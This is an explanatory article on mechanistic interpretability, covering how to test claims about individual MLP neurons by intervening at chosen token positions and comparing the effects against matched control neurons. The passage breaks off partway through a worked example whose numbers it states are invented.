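# Testing Neuron Hypotheses by Intervening at Chosen Token Positions with Matched Control Neurons

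## Neurons, token positions and what a neuron hypothesis claims

A neuron hypothesis is a claim that a specific unit inside a language model does a specific job at a specific place in a text. For example, a unit might push the answer toward "Paris" at the last word of a question about France. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's outputs by how its internal parts work, test such a claim by altering the unit at that place and measuring how the output changes. They then make the same change to matched controls, which are units that resemble the first one but lack its supposed job. If the controls produce the same effect, the test does not support the hypothesis.

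### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) divides their computation into three phases. An embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), a stack of layers transforms these vectors, and an unembedding turns the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The system then picks a next token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

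A token position is one place in this sequence. Every layer computes its own values at every position, so a 30-layer model processing a ten-token prompt produces 300 sets of internal values.

The vector at each position grows by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the term "residual stream" for it: the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer reads the stream and adds its results back in:

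stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The two additions come from attention and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. It is causal in these models, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP, which contains the neurons, processes each position separately.

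### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most recent open models, including Llama and Qwen, use a gated MLP. If x is the residual stream at one position after a rescaling step (normalisation), the MLP computes

a = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

MLP output = W_down a

Training sets the weight matrices W_gate, W_up and W_down, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative.

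A neuron is one coordinate of a, the vector just before the down-projection W_down. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 14,336 of them in each layer and the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it has 9,216, as Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva report in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026). Writing out the multiplication by W_down shows what each one contributes:

MLP output = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + a_3 w_3 + …

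Here w_j is the j-th column of W_down, so neuron j adds a_j times w_j to the residual stream at that position. The output vector w_j is the same for every text, and only the activation a_j varies. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) likewise describes the activation as determining how strongly the model writes the neuron's output vector back to the stream.

Some papers apply the word "neuron" to coordinates of the MLP's output or of the residual stream. This matters because nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This isn't true inside the MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*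 (2024) gives this as the reason single neurons there are more likely to mean something on their own. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice between singular and plural verbs, and needed about a hundred times fewer units before the down-projection than after it.

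Most neurons mix several concepts, as Avrahamy and colleagues note, so the role that a neuron hypothesis describes is usually only one of several that the neuron has.

### Positive and negative activations

A neuron in a gated MLP can have a large positive or a large negative activation, so it isn't simply on or off. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains why. The activation is the product of two factors. The gate factor, SiLU(W_gate x), can be large only when it is positive, but the other factor, W_up x, can be large in either direction. Suppose the gate's input is 3, so that SiLU returns about 2.86. If W_up x is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds its output vector, whereas if W_up x is −2, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts that vector. A gate input slightly below zero makes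 SiLU slightly negative, which also reverses the activation's sign, but only for small activations.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) recorded the sign of each neuron's activation on single tokens and compared the signs with 175 concepts. It found that individual neurons' signs track concepts even after multiplication by the gate.

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it shows how different a neuron's positive and negative activations can be. (Gemma's gate uses GELU, a function similar to SiLU, but the same reasoning applies.) Avrahamy and colleagues found that the neuron's activation reaches +2.76 on program code full of comparison and minus operators, +2.74 on a formal statement about subtracting and adding negatives, and −4.53 on a sentence saying that something "wasn't until 1817". They also used the neuron's weights to predict which words each sign should promote. A positive activation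 should favour "negative" and "positive", along with dashes and closing brackets. A negative one should favour "wasn't", "didn't", "wait", and "until" in several languages. Their method therefore writes a separate description for each sign. Confirming these predictions would take an intervention on running text, but they already show why "neuron 9005 is about negation" is too vague to test. Setting the neuron to zero should make "negative" less likely where the activation was positive, and "until" less likely where it was below zero.

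Three properties of an activation recur in these tests:

- Polarity is whether the activation is positive or negative when the neuron is said to do its job.
- Magnitude is the size of the activation, or of the change that an intervention makes to it, regardless of sign.
- Support is the share of the tested prompts or positions at which the neuron is active with the stated polarity.

If a neuron has activations of −4, −3, −5, +0.1 and −4 on five prompts, and anything beyond 1 in size counts as active, then its polarity is negative, its support is 80%, and its average magnitude when active is 4. Its average magnitude over all five prompts is 3.2, so researchers have to specify which average they mean. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that reads images and text, uses the mean absolute activation. This is a reasonable measure of magnitude, but it is the same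 for a neuron that is always at +3 and one that alternates between +3 and −3.

Gerstner and Schütze observe that reversing the signs of both a neuron's W_up weights and its output vector leaves its behaviour unchanged, so raw polarity (plus or minus) is an imperfect basis for matching neurons.

### The logit margin

The usual way to measure an intervention's effect is the logit margin, which is the logit of one candidate token minus the logit of a named alternative. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a logit of 14.0 and "Lyon" 11.5. The margin is 2.5, which makes "Paris" about twelve times as probable as "Lyon", since softmax turns a difference of 2.5 into a ratio of e^2.5. If zeroing a neuron lowers the "Paris" logit to 13.2 and leaves the "Lyon" logit unchanged, the margin falls to 1.7 and the ratio to about five and a half. The model still answers "Paris",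 so this change would not be visible in the output text.

Arora and colleagues use the same quantity for grammar, subtracting the logit of "is" from the logit of "are" after "The parents". Because the margin is a difference, adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the margin nor the softmax output. But a falling margin doesn't show whether the answer's logit fell or the alternative's rose, and a third token's logit can rise above both without changing the margin.

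The margin also makes the role of polarity concrete. The unembedding holds one vector u for each token, and a token's logit is the product of that vector with the final, normalised stream. Apart from a scale factor that the normalisation sets, neuron j's direct push on the margin is

a_j × [w_j · (u_Paris − u_Lyon)]

A negative activation can therefore favour "Paris" if the output vector points away from "Paris" and toward "Lyon", because the negative sign reverses the vector's direction.

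### From a description to a hypothesis

Automatic labelling tools produce phrases like "a neuron about capitals". Arora and colleagues discuss neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they write as L23/N8079-, with the minus sign marking its negative activations. Its machine-written description refers, roughly, to the word "is" in text about state capitals. They singled it out because it had the highest attribution score (an estimate of influence on the output) in a group of neurons that seemed to make the model name a capital.

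The description concerns when the neuron is active. It makes no prediction about what would happen to the answer if the neuron were different, so nothing that happened to the answer could count against it. A full hypothesis supplies what is missing. One could read:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Neuron | Number 8079 in layer 23 |
| Position | The final "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" |
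| Polarity | Negative |
| Expected change | Setting the activation to zero there lowers logit("Austin") − logit("Texas") |
| Result that would count against it | The margin holds steady or rises, or falls no further than it does on average for the matched controls |

Evidence supports the choice of "Texas" as the alternative. Arora and colleagues tested 50 questions of this type and could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of them by scaling this one neuron.

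The stated polarity adds a second prediction. If a negative activation supports "Austin", then doubling it should raise the margin and zeroing it should lower the margin. If both changes lower the margin, the model is probably just sensitive to any disturbance at that point, which is a much less interesting finding.

When a hypothesis covers many prompts, it has to specify the position by its role, such as "the last prompt token", because prompts differ in length. It also helps to write down what result would count against the hypothesis before running the experiment. With 14,336 neurons in a layer and a choice of positions and alternative tokens, a researcher who decides what counts as success after seeing the results will nearly always find a success.

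### What a change at one position can reach

A position-restricted intervention directly changes only the chosen neurons at the specified token positions. The architecture determines which other activations it can affect indirectly.

Suppose we change one neuron in layer 12 at position 6 of a ten-token prompt. The other neurons in that layer at that position keep their values, because they are all computed from the same input x and not from each other. The residual stream at position 6 changes by w_j times the difference between the new and old activations. In layer 13, attention and the MLP at position 6 both receive the altered stream. Attention at positions 7 to 10 can also use information from position 6, and so can carry part of the change forward. The change can then spread through every remaining layer at positions 6 to 10. Positions 1 to 5 stay unchanged at every layer, because causal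 attention doesn't use information from later positions.

There is no side route. Liang and colleagues state as a proposition that, in a standard transformer, the residual stream is the only channel between components at different layers and positions. (They leave aside some newer designs with extra connections across layers.)

The model's next-token prediction comes from the last position, so a change at "Dallas" in the middle of a question can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries its effect to later positions. No attention follows a change in the final layer, so such a change can affect the next token only if it is made at the last position. A change at the last prompt token reaches the next-token logits directly. Once it makes the model print a different token, though, later predictions also differ because the text itself is different, so margins on the very next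 token are easier to interpret.

The later layers also respond to what they receive. Information in the residual stream persists unless something removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove it by writing the negative of what they read. The measured effect of an intervention is the neuron's direct effect plus all the later layers' responses, so it can be larger or smaller than you would predict from the weights, or opposite in sign.

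### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose that a neuron is strongly active whenever a question concerns France. Someone might conclude any of the following:

1. The neuron is active when X occurs (here, when the question is about France).
2. The output depends on the neuron.
3. The output depends on the information about X that the neuron carries.

People easily move from one claim to the next. The claim about activity needs only observation and a check that the neuron is less active when X is absent. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call such evidence associational. They include machine-written descriptions in this category, because accurately predicting when a unit activates on new text does not show that the unit causes anything. In their running example, a model's internal values predict whether it will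 refuse a request. Refusal can then be read from those values, but some earlier part of the model may be causing both the values and the refusal.

To show that the output depends on the neuron, a researcher has to change the neuron. Even then, according to Joshi and colleagues, the researcher can conclude only that this intervention altered the output under the conditions tested, not that they have found the mechanism.

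Removing a neuron cannot establish the further claim that the model depends on the information the neuron carries. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed twelve neurons in a small Qwen model at the last token of questions about capitals, and the margin fell by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions barely changed the margin. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so the model depended on their presence, but there was no sign that they carried information about which capital to name. Evidence that a model depends on a neuron's information about X has to come from changing the activation as a change in X would, and finding that the answer changes to match.

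## What activation records and written descriptions can establish

Most neuron hypotheses begin with observation. A researcher runs a model on some prompts, lists the strongly active neurons, and reads a short description of each.

### How a neuron gets its description

Another language model usually writes the description. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the method in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, brought the cost down to about five cents per neuron and covered all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their procedure has four steps:

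1. Run the model on a large collection of web pages and chats, cut into pieces of up to 95 tokens. Keep the pieces in which the neuron's activation is highest and, as a separate set, those in which it is most negative.
2. Show 10 to 20 pieces from one set to an "explainer" model, with the most strongly activating tokens marked, and ask what they have in common. Repeat with different selections to get 25 candidate descriptions.
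3. Give each candidate to a "simulator" model, which uses it to predict the neuron's activation at every token of 25 new pieces. Twenty of these activate the neuron strongly and five are random. The candidate's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest score.

Scoring matters because the explainer's guesses vary widely in quality. For the positive activations of one neuron in the last layer, the candidate description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.61 for the finished descriptions, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote.

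The procedure describes each polarity separately, which suits gated MLPs. One neuron's highest activations came on text about the East Coast and other eastern places, and its most negative ones on text about the Pacific Northwest. But the descriptions are based only on extreme activations. Choi and colleagues point out that a neuron can strongly influence an output at a much less extreme activation, where the description may not apply.

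### What a high score leaves open

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested how reliable OpenAI's most confident descriptions were. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the set. For each description, they asked GPT-3.5 for words that fit it and put these words into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron was active and checked whether those words fit the description.

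The neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the words on which the neurons were active. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300, a higher score didn't go with a more accurate description. (All the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, though, which leaves little room for a correlation to show.)

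A description can score well and still be wrong often, because the excerpts used for scoring may not include any that would expose the error. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's scoring used five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. The strongly activating excerpts all contain "2000", so they fit the description. Only a random excerpt containing "2001" could expose the error, and if one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%. Choi and colleagues' scoring set also has just five random excerpts, so it probably shares this weakness.

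Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the concepts the descriptions name. They replaced the activations of selected neurons with those neurons' activations on another prompt, either at the tokens naming the concept or at the last token. For example, if some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

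Huang and colleagues selected neurons for this test in three ways: by the score of a relevant description, at random, and by how much more active the neuron was on the concept's tokens than on other tokens. Neurons with high-scoring descriptions did about as well as random ones, except when the concept was numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons selected by their activations did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. The random neurons were equal in number and came from the same layer or group of layers, but they weren't matched on polarity, magnitude or support.

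So the activation records were a better guide to causally important neurons than GPT-4's written descriptions. But this result is for sets of hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer. Arora and colleagues later found a counterexample by scaling one neuron to turn capitals into states, though they used a newer model and a different intervention. The gap between what researchers can read from activations and what they can control is common. It also appears in audio models and with hallucination detectors, which predict well but steer poorly.

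Later work has tried to include a neuron's effect on the output in its description. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, object that ordinary descriptions cover only the token where a neuron is active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In more than half of cases, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction. Their explainer therefore uses estimates of which input tokens caused the activation and which output tokens the activation makes more likely. On questions about state capitals, the resulting descriptions predicted the estimated output effects with an average correlation of about 0.8. These descriptions are closer to what a neuron hypothesis needs, but the correlation measures agreement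 with estimated effects, not with the result of an intervention.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a similar problem with newer tools that translate a model's internal state into sentences and check each sentence by trying to reconstruct the state from it. The paper discusses three rival explanations that this check couldn't distinguish. Altering the state would have distinguished them, because only one predicted what the model would do next.

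### An audit of moral prompts

A recent study shows how much a purely observational record can contain, and what is missing from it. Transluce, the organisation that published Choi and colleagues' descriptions, has a dashboard that lists the strongly active neurons for any prompt. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, used it on 54 moral prompts in four batteries:

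- 17 classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself
- 6 role-playing scenarios
- 15 versions of the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five) with different ways of diverting it
- 16 versions with different kinds of people on the tracks

They counted a neuron as ethics-labelled if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", apart from 88 neurons that they excluded because the word had an unrelated sense. They distinguish four things that an audit might target, and measured three of them:

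| Audit target | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of listed neurons that are ethics-labelled | About 5% in every battery |
| Ranking | Place of the first ethics-labelled neuron when the list runs from the highest score down | Median of 3 in both trolley batteries and 9 in the other two |
| Behaviour | The model's verdict in the 31 trolley prompts | 19 for intervening, 1 against, 11 with no clear recommendation |
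| Causal contribution | Not measured | Would need an intervention with the verdict as the outcome |

The 5% figure is hard to interpret because Dasdan and colleagues ran no comparable prompts on non-moral subjects. Perhaps 5% of the neurons listed for a prompt about gardening would also have ethics labels. The researchers warn against concluding from the figure that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers, since neurons with medical or legal descriptions may carry morally relevant information.

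The ranking result is more striking, but much of it depends on one neuron. L16/N3837, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and utilitarianism, was in the top ten for all 31 trolley prompts. When Dasdan and colleagues removed its ethics label, the trolley medians moved from 3 to 6 and 7. The lists also vary between runs. Two prompts that differed only in spacing had their first ethics-labelled neuron in fourth and second place, and shared only six of their top ten neurons.

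### The missing token

Even if this audit's ranking were stable, it could not provide a hypothesis about particular token positions, because the export doesn't record which token produced each score. Dasdan and colleagues worked out from the dashboard's source code that it scans the whole conversation, including formatting tokens, the prompt and the model's own answer. It then keeps one row per neuron, with the highest score that passes its filters.

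The top score of L16/N3837 might therefore come from "five people" in the prompt, from the last prompt token, or from a word like "utilitarian" in the answer. Each possibility requires a different experiment. Changing the neuron at the last prompt token could alter the verdict, but changing it at a word after the verdict could not, because later positions cannot influence earlier ones.

The scores also leave polarity unclear, because the dashboard divides each activation by an extreme value from that neuron's own distribution, and a negative activation divided by a negative extreme gives a positive score. Dasdan and colleagues collected the verdicts and the neuron lists in separate runs, in which the model wrote different answers, so they can't link a list to a verdict.

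Testing L16/N3837 at a chosen token therefore requires collecting activations again. Each run has to record the neuron's raw, signed activation at every position, keep the prompt separate from the answer, and save the answer. This isn't difficult with an open model, and it also provides the polarity, magnitude and support needed to choose controls. Dasdan and colleagues also call for measuring prompt and answer separately, then intervening with matched controls.

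### Ranking the candidates

In a model with 458,752 neurons, recording activations at every token of a ten-token prompt gives almost 4.6 million pairs of a neuron and a position. Intervening on each pair across many prompts would take far too long, so researchers rank the pairs by a measure that is faster to compute and test only the highest-ranked ones.

One way to rank neurons is by activation difference, which is a neuron's average activation on prompts with X minus its average on prompts without X, at the same position. The calculation doesn't use the model's output, so a neuron that responds to X but has no effect on the answer can still rank first.

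Attribution takes the output into account. The usual form multiplies the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the margin m changes as the activation changes:

attribution of neuron j = a_j × ∂m/∂a_j

This estimates how far the margin would fall if the activation were zero. When there is a contrasting prompt, the difference between the two activations replaces a_j, and the result estimates the effect of swapping one value for the other.

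Suppose neuron A has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.01, while neuron B has an activation of −0.5 and a gradient of −0.6. Neuron A's activation is eight times as large in magnitude, but its attribution (activation times gradient) is only 0.04, compared with 0.3 for neuron B. Neuron B's attribution is positive because its negative activation supports the answer. Attribution therefore suggests a polarity and an expected change, both of which a hypothesis has to state.

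The estimate is exact only if the margin changes linearly with the activation, and the model's nonlinear functions make that unlikely for large changes. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two activation values. Arora and colleagues got better results from a method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers for a given prompt. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

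They tested the rankings on subject-verb agreement by keeping the top neurons and setting all the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of it. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two in these circuits. The list of candidates for even a simple grammatical choice can therefore have a hundred or more entries, and a single neuron at a single position will often have only a small effect.

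For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues started with a list of 257 neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the groups, scaling the activations changed the model's top answer in a way that suited the group's name. Scaling the "state" group didn't change the top answer. High attribution and a fitting description together supported a good guess about what a group did, but that guess still needed testing.

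### Stable rankings can still be wrong

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking a ranking by recomputing it from different text, to see whether it stays the same, can be badly misleading. The paper compares several ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. It calls these "neuron rows", but they come from attention as well as the MLP, and zeroing one affects every token position. For each ranking, the researchers zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. Zeroing unimportant rows should raise perplexity only a little.

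Ranking rows by mean activation was extremely stable in Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.994 between the rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples. Yet zeroing the rows it ranked least important raised perplexity to about 140,000. Integrated gradients was slightly less stable, at 0.965, but zeroing its lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity only to 98. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the family that includes RelP, was the least stable method in this comparison, but it had the largest gap between the damage from zeroing its top-ranked rows and the damage from zeroing its bottom-ranked rows.

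The same thing happened when Eswar and colleagues tried to make the model refuse hateful requests by zeroing rows that seemed to promote compliance. Zeroing rows chosen by attribution raised the refusal rate from 49% to over 80%, whereas zeroing rows chosen by mean activation lowered it to 12%. Zeroing random rows, with the same number taken from each layer as in one of the attribution-based sets, gave an average refusal rate of 27%. This control shows that attribution had found more than the right layers, but it doesn't match polarity, activation magnitude or support.

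Activation size therefore seems a poor basis for a short list. This is a reason for caution about the top of Dasdan and colleagues' lists, because their scores are also a form of activation size. Activations can still be useful for ranking. Huang and colleagues' successful selection method also used them, but it compared tokens that expressed the concept with tokens that didn't.

A ranking that passes a causal test may still miss other neurons that matter. Eswar and colleagues found that their two main attribution methods shared only 3–6% of top rows, and that both sets produced refusals. They do not claim that either set is necessary.

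### Freezing the list before the test

Any method of ranking a very long list of neurons will put some near the top by luck. If an irrelevant neuron has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking relevant on a given set of prompts, about 459 of the model's neurons will look relevant by chance. Retesting them on the same prompts won't reveal this, because the same accidents of wording are still there.

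To avoid this, the researcher divides the prompts into discovery and held-out sets before looking at any activations. They rank neurons on the discovery prompts, pick perhaps ten, and write a full hypothesis for each. They freeze the list and predictions before intervening on the held-out prompts, and count every neuron on the list in the results, including the failures. Ten useless neurons, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, would produce a false success in about one in a hundred such studies.

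Dasdan and colleagues openly report an example of what this prevents. After looking at their lists, they noticed a neuron whose description was about pulling levers. It was among the five highest-scoring neurons without an ethics label in 7 of the 16 prompts that varied the people, but in only 1 of the 15 that varied the mechanism. A significance test gave p = 0.037, but because they had chosen the neuron for its pattern, the result is much weaker evidence than it would be for a neuron named in advance. The wording of the prompts could also explain the pattern, since all 16 contain the word "lever" and most of the 15 don't.

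Held-out prompts also have to differ from the discovery prompts in the ways the hypothesis is supposed to cover. For each grammatical task, Arora and colleagues ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 others. Both sets came from the same templates, so success shows that the neurons work for new nouns and verbs, but doesn't show whether they work for new sentence structures. For a hypothesis about capitals, the held-out set should include new places and at least one new way of asking the question.

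## Choosing control neurons matched on layer, polarity, magnitude and support

Suppose a researcher zeroes a neuron from the frozen list and the margin falls by 0.90. That drop alone is little evidence for the hypothesis, because zeroing almost any active neuron changes the margin somewhat. Comparing the target with control neurons helps only if the controls resemble it in the other ways that affect the margin. A control that is almost never active will have a small average effect, so the target's effect will look large by comparison whether or not the hypothesis is true.

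### What each match rules out

Matching on layer rules out depth in the network as the explanation for a target neuron's larger effect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions. Each deleted feature was tied to one word, and they measured how far the model's logit for that word fell. In Gemma-2-2B, deletions in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in the first quarter. A late-layer target would therefore have a larger effect than early-layer controls on this measure even if it were an ordinary neuron for its depth.

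Target and control neurons in the same layer also add to the same residual stream vector on a given prompt, so two changes of equal length are equal relative to the stream. Across layers they may not be, because the stream's length can vary. *FearCaut-Qwen* reports average stream lengths of about 244 to 391 over three neighbouring layers, so a change of length 10 would be 4% of the stream in one of them and under 3% in another.

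Matching on polarity is meant to rule out the direction of the change as the reason a target differs from its controls. Suppose ten controls push toward the answer and ten push away from it, so that zeroing any of the first ten lowers the margin by 0.4 and zeroing any of the others raises it by 0.4. The twenty effects average zero, which makes a target with an effect of 0.90 look very unusual. The gap shrinks from 0.90 to 0.50 when the target is compared only with the ten controls that push the same way.

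Magnitude is the most obvious rival explanation, because a bigger disturbance usually does more damage.

Support matters because researchers average effects over prompts. Suppose a target and a control both lower the margin by 1.0 whenever they are active and have no effect otherwise. If the target is active on 85% of prompts and the control on 20%, their average effects are 0.85 and 0.20, even though their effects are equal when active. Cho and colleagues avoid this dilution by averaging each feature's effect only over the positions where it is active, but a target and its control may then be tested on different text.

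### What magnitude matching should equalise

The rest of the model receives a neuron's activation multiplied by its output vector, so matching control neurons only on average activation size, |a_j|, can leave the disturbances very unequal.

Zeroing neuron j removes the term a_j w_j from the residual stream, which changes the stream by a vector of length

|a_j| · ‖w_j‖

where ‖w_j‖ is the length of the output vector. Replacing the activation with another value, a_j′, changes the stream by (a_j′ − a_j) w_j, which has length

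|a_j − a_j′| · ‖w_j‖

If two neurons both have an activation of 3 but their output vectors have lengths 0.4 and 1.2, zeroing the second changes the residual stream three times as much.

A more fundamental problem with relying on |a_j| is that it depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale for the weights, while |a_j| · ‖w_j‖ does not. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) points out that in a gated MLP one can multiply a neuron's row of W_up by any positive number c and divide its output vector by c without changing the model's output. With c = 10, an activation of 0.3 becomes 3 and the output vector becomes a tenth as long, so their product stays the same. Kim notes that common tools for compressing models make rescalings of this general kind, so the issue can arise in practice.

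This rescaling changes raw gradients but not attribution scores, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows. Kim rescaled the attention heads of a small text classifier without changing any of its predictions, then used raw gradients to choose 22 heads to remove from each version. The two selections differed in four heads, and after the removals one version was 95% accurate and the other 51%.

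The two formulas can also require different controls. Suppose a target neuron's activation is nearly constant across prompts, as it was for Yavuz's neurons, and replacement changes it from −2.4 to −2.3. Suppose replacement also changes the activation of a control with an equally long output vector from −2.4 to +1.0. The two neurons match exactly for zeroing, but replacement changes the control 34 times as much as the target. A researcher who plans both tests should match controls separately for each.

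A control set of neurons should match the target set on the length of the summed change, which depends on the directions of the individual changes as well as their lengths. Two changes of length 1 add up to a change of length 2 if their output vectors point the same way, about 1.4 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they are opposite. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches sets of autoencoder features this way, adding randomly ordered features to the control set until the length of their combined contribution is within a tolerance of the target set's.

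Arbitrary directions can be matched to a target much more closely than control neurons can, because a researcher can scale a direction to any length. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) accepted a random control only if its length was identical to the target's in 16-bit arithmetic. The model determines the length of the change from zeroing a neuron, so neuron studies need to allow some difference in length between target and control.

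### Why the sign is partly a convention

Gerstner and Schütze's observation about reversing signs follows from the formula for a neuron's contribution to the stream. The activation a_j is the gate factor multiplied by r_j · x, where r_j is neuron j's row of W_up. Replacing r_j with −r_j therefore changes a_j to −a_j for every input x. If w_j is also replaced with −w_j, the neuron contributes (−a_j)(−w_j) = a_j w_j, the same vector as before, so every later activation and logit is unchanged. But the neuron's recorded activations now have the opposite sign, so a polarity that would have been reported as negative is reported as positive.

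Polarity is still meaningful within one neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that large activations in gated MLPs are positive about as often as negative, and that a neuron responds to a single direction in its input within each of these two ranges. But a shared sign is no evidence that two different neurons do similar things. A researcher who requires controls to have the target's raw sign may discard about half the candidates without making the rest any more like the target.

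A better basis is the sign of the neuron's direct push on the margin, which the first section gave as

a_j × [w_j · (u_answer − u_alternative)]

The reversal changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. Kim's rescaling also leaves the product unchanged. If the target pushes toward "Austin" and away from "Texas", its controls should too. Their average effect then measures the effect of removing an ordinary push toward the answer, which is a stricter baseline for the target.

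This alternative has two weaknesses. First, the direct push leaves out everything that later layers do with the neuron's output, so it is a poor measure of the effect of a neuron near the start of the network. For such neurons, the sign of the attribution score is probably the better choice, because the gradient takes later layers into account. That sign is also unaffected by the reversal. Second, many hypotheses claim, in part, that the neuron pushes toward the answer. If the controls match the target only on the sign of this push, the target can still have a distinctly larger effect, but matching closely on size would require the controls to have much of the effect being tested.

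### The matching procedure

A researcher can choose the controls for a single target in five steps, all before intervening on the held-out prompts.

1. Measure. Run the discovery prompts and record the signed activation of every neuron in the target's layer at the tested position. For each neuron, compute its support, the average length of the change that the planned intervention would make, and the sign of its direct push.
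2. Exclude. Remove every neuron on the frozen list, neurons that narrowly missed it, and near-duplicates of the target. A near-duplicate might be a neuron whose activations rise and fall with the target's across prompts, or one whose output vector lies almost along the same line.
3. Filter. Keep neurons with the right sign and with support close to the target's, for example within 0.05.
4. Draw. From those that remain, take the neurons whose change is nearest in length to the target's, and reject any outside a set tolerance, such as 10%.
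5. Report. Give the target's value and the controls' average and range for each property, and the number of controls that fell outside the tolerance if the researcher had to accept any.

The measurements in the first step should be taken at the token position where the intervention happens. A neuron can be very active on a place name and almost inactive at the last prompt token, so an average over the whole prompt may not describe its activity at either position.

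Support also depends on the cut-off for counting a neuron as active, because almost every activation in a gated MLP is nonzero. A cut-off on |a_j| has the same problem with arbitrary units as a match on |a_j|, but a cut-off on |a_j| · ‖w_j‖ avoids this problem.

The balance report should also cover the held-out prompts. Researchers often pick targets for their extreme values on the discovery prompts, and some of that extremeness will be luck. The target's activation may then be smaller on new prompts while the controls' activations stay about the same, so the intervention would disturb the controls more than the target. Recording activations on the held-out prompts does not reveal the effects of the interventions, so the check is harmless if the researcher fixes the controls first.

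The researcher must never drop a control because zeroing it lowered the margin. Removing the controls with large effects guarantees that the target will stand out.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The hypothesis is that a neuron in layer 20 favors "Austin" over "Texas" at the last prompt token. On the discovery prompts, its activation averages −2.4 when it is active, and its support is 0.85. Its output vector has length 0.50, so zeroing it changes the stream by 1.20. The researcher will accept control neurons whose change is within 10% of this (1.08 to 1.32) and whose support is between 0.80 and 0.90. All seven candidates push directly toward "Austin".

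| Neuron | Layer | Activation | Output vector length | Change from zeroing | Support | Decision |
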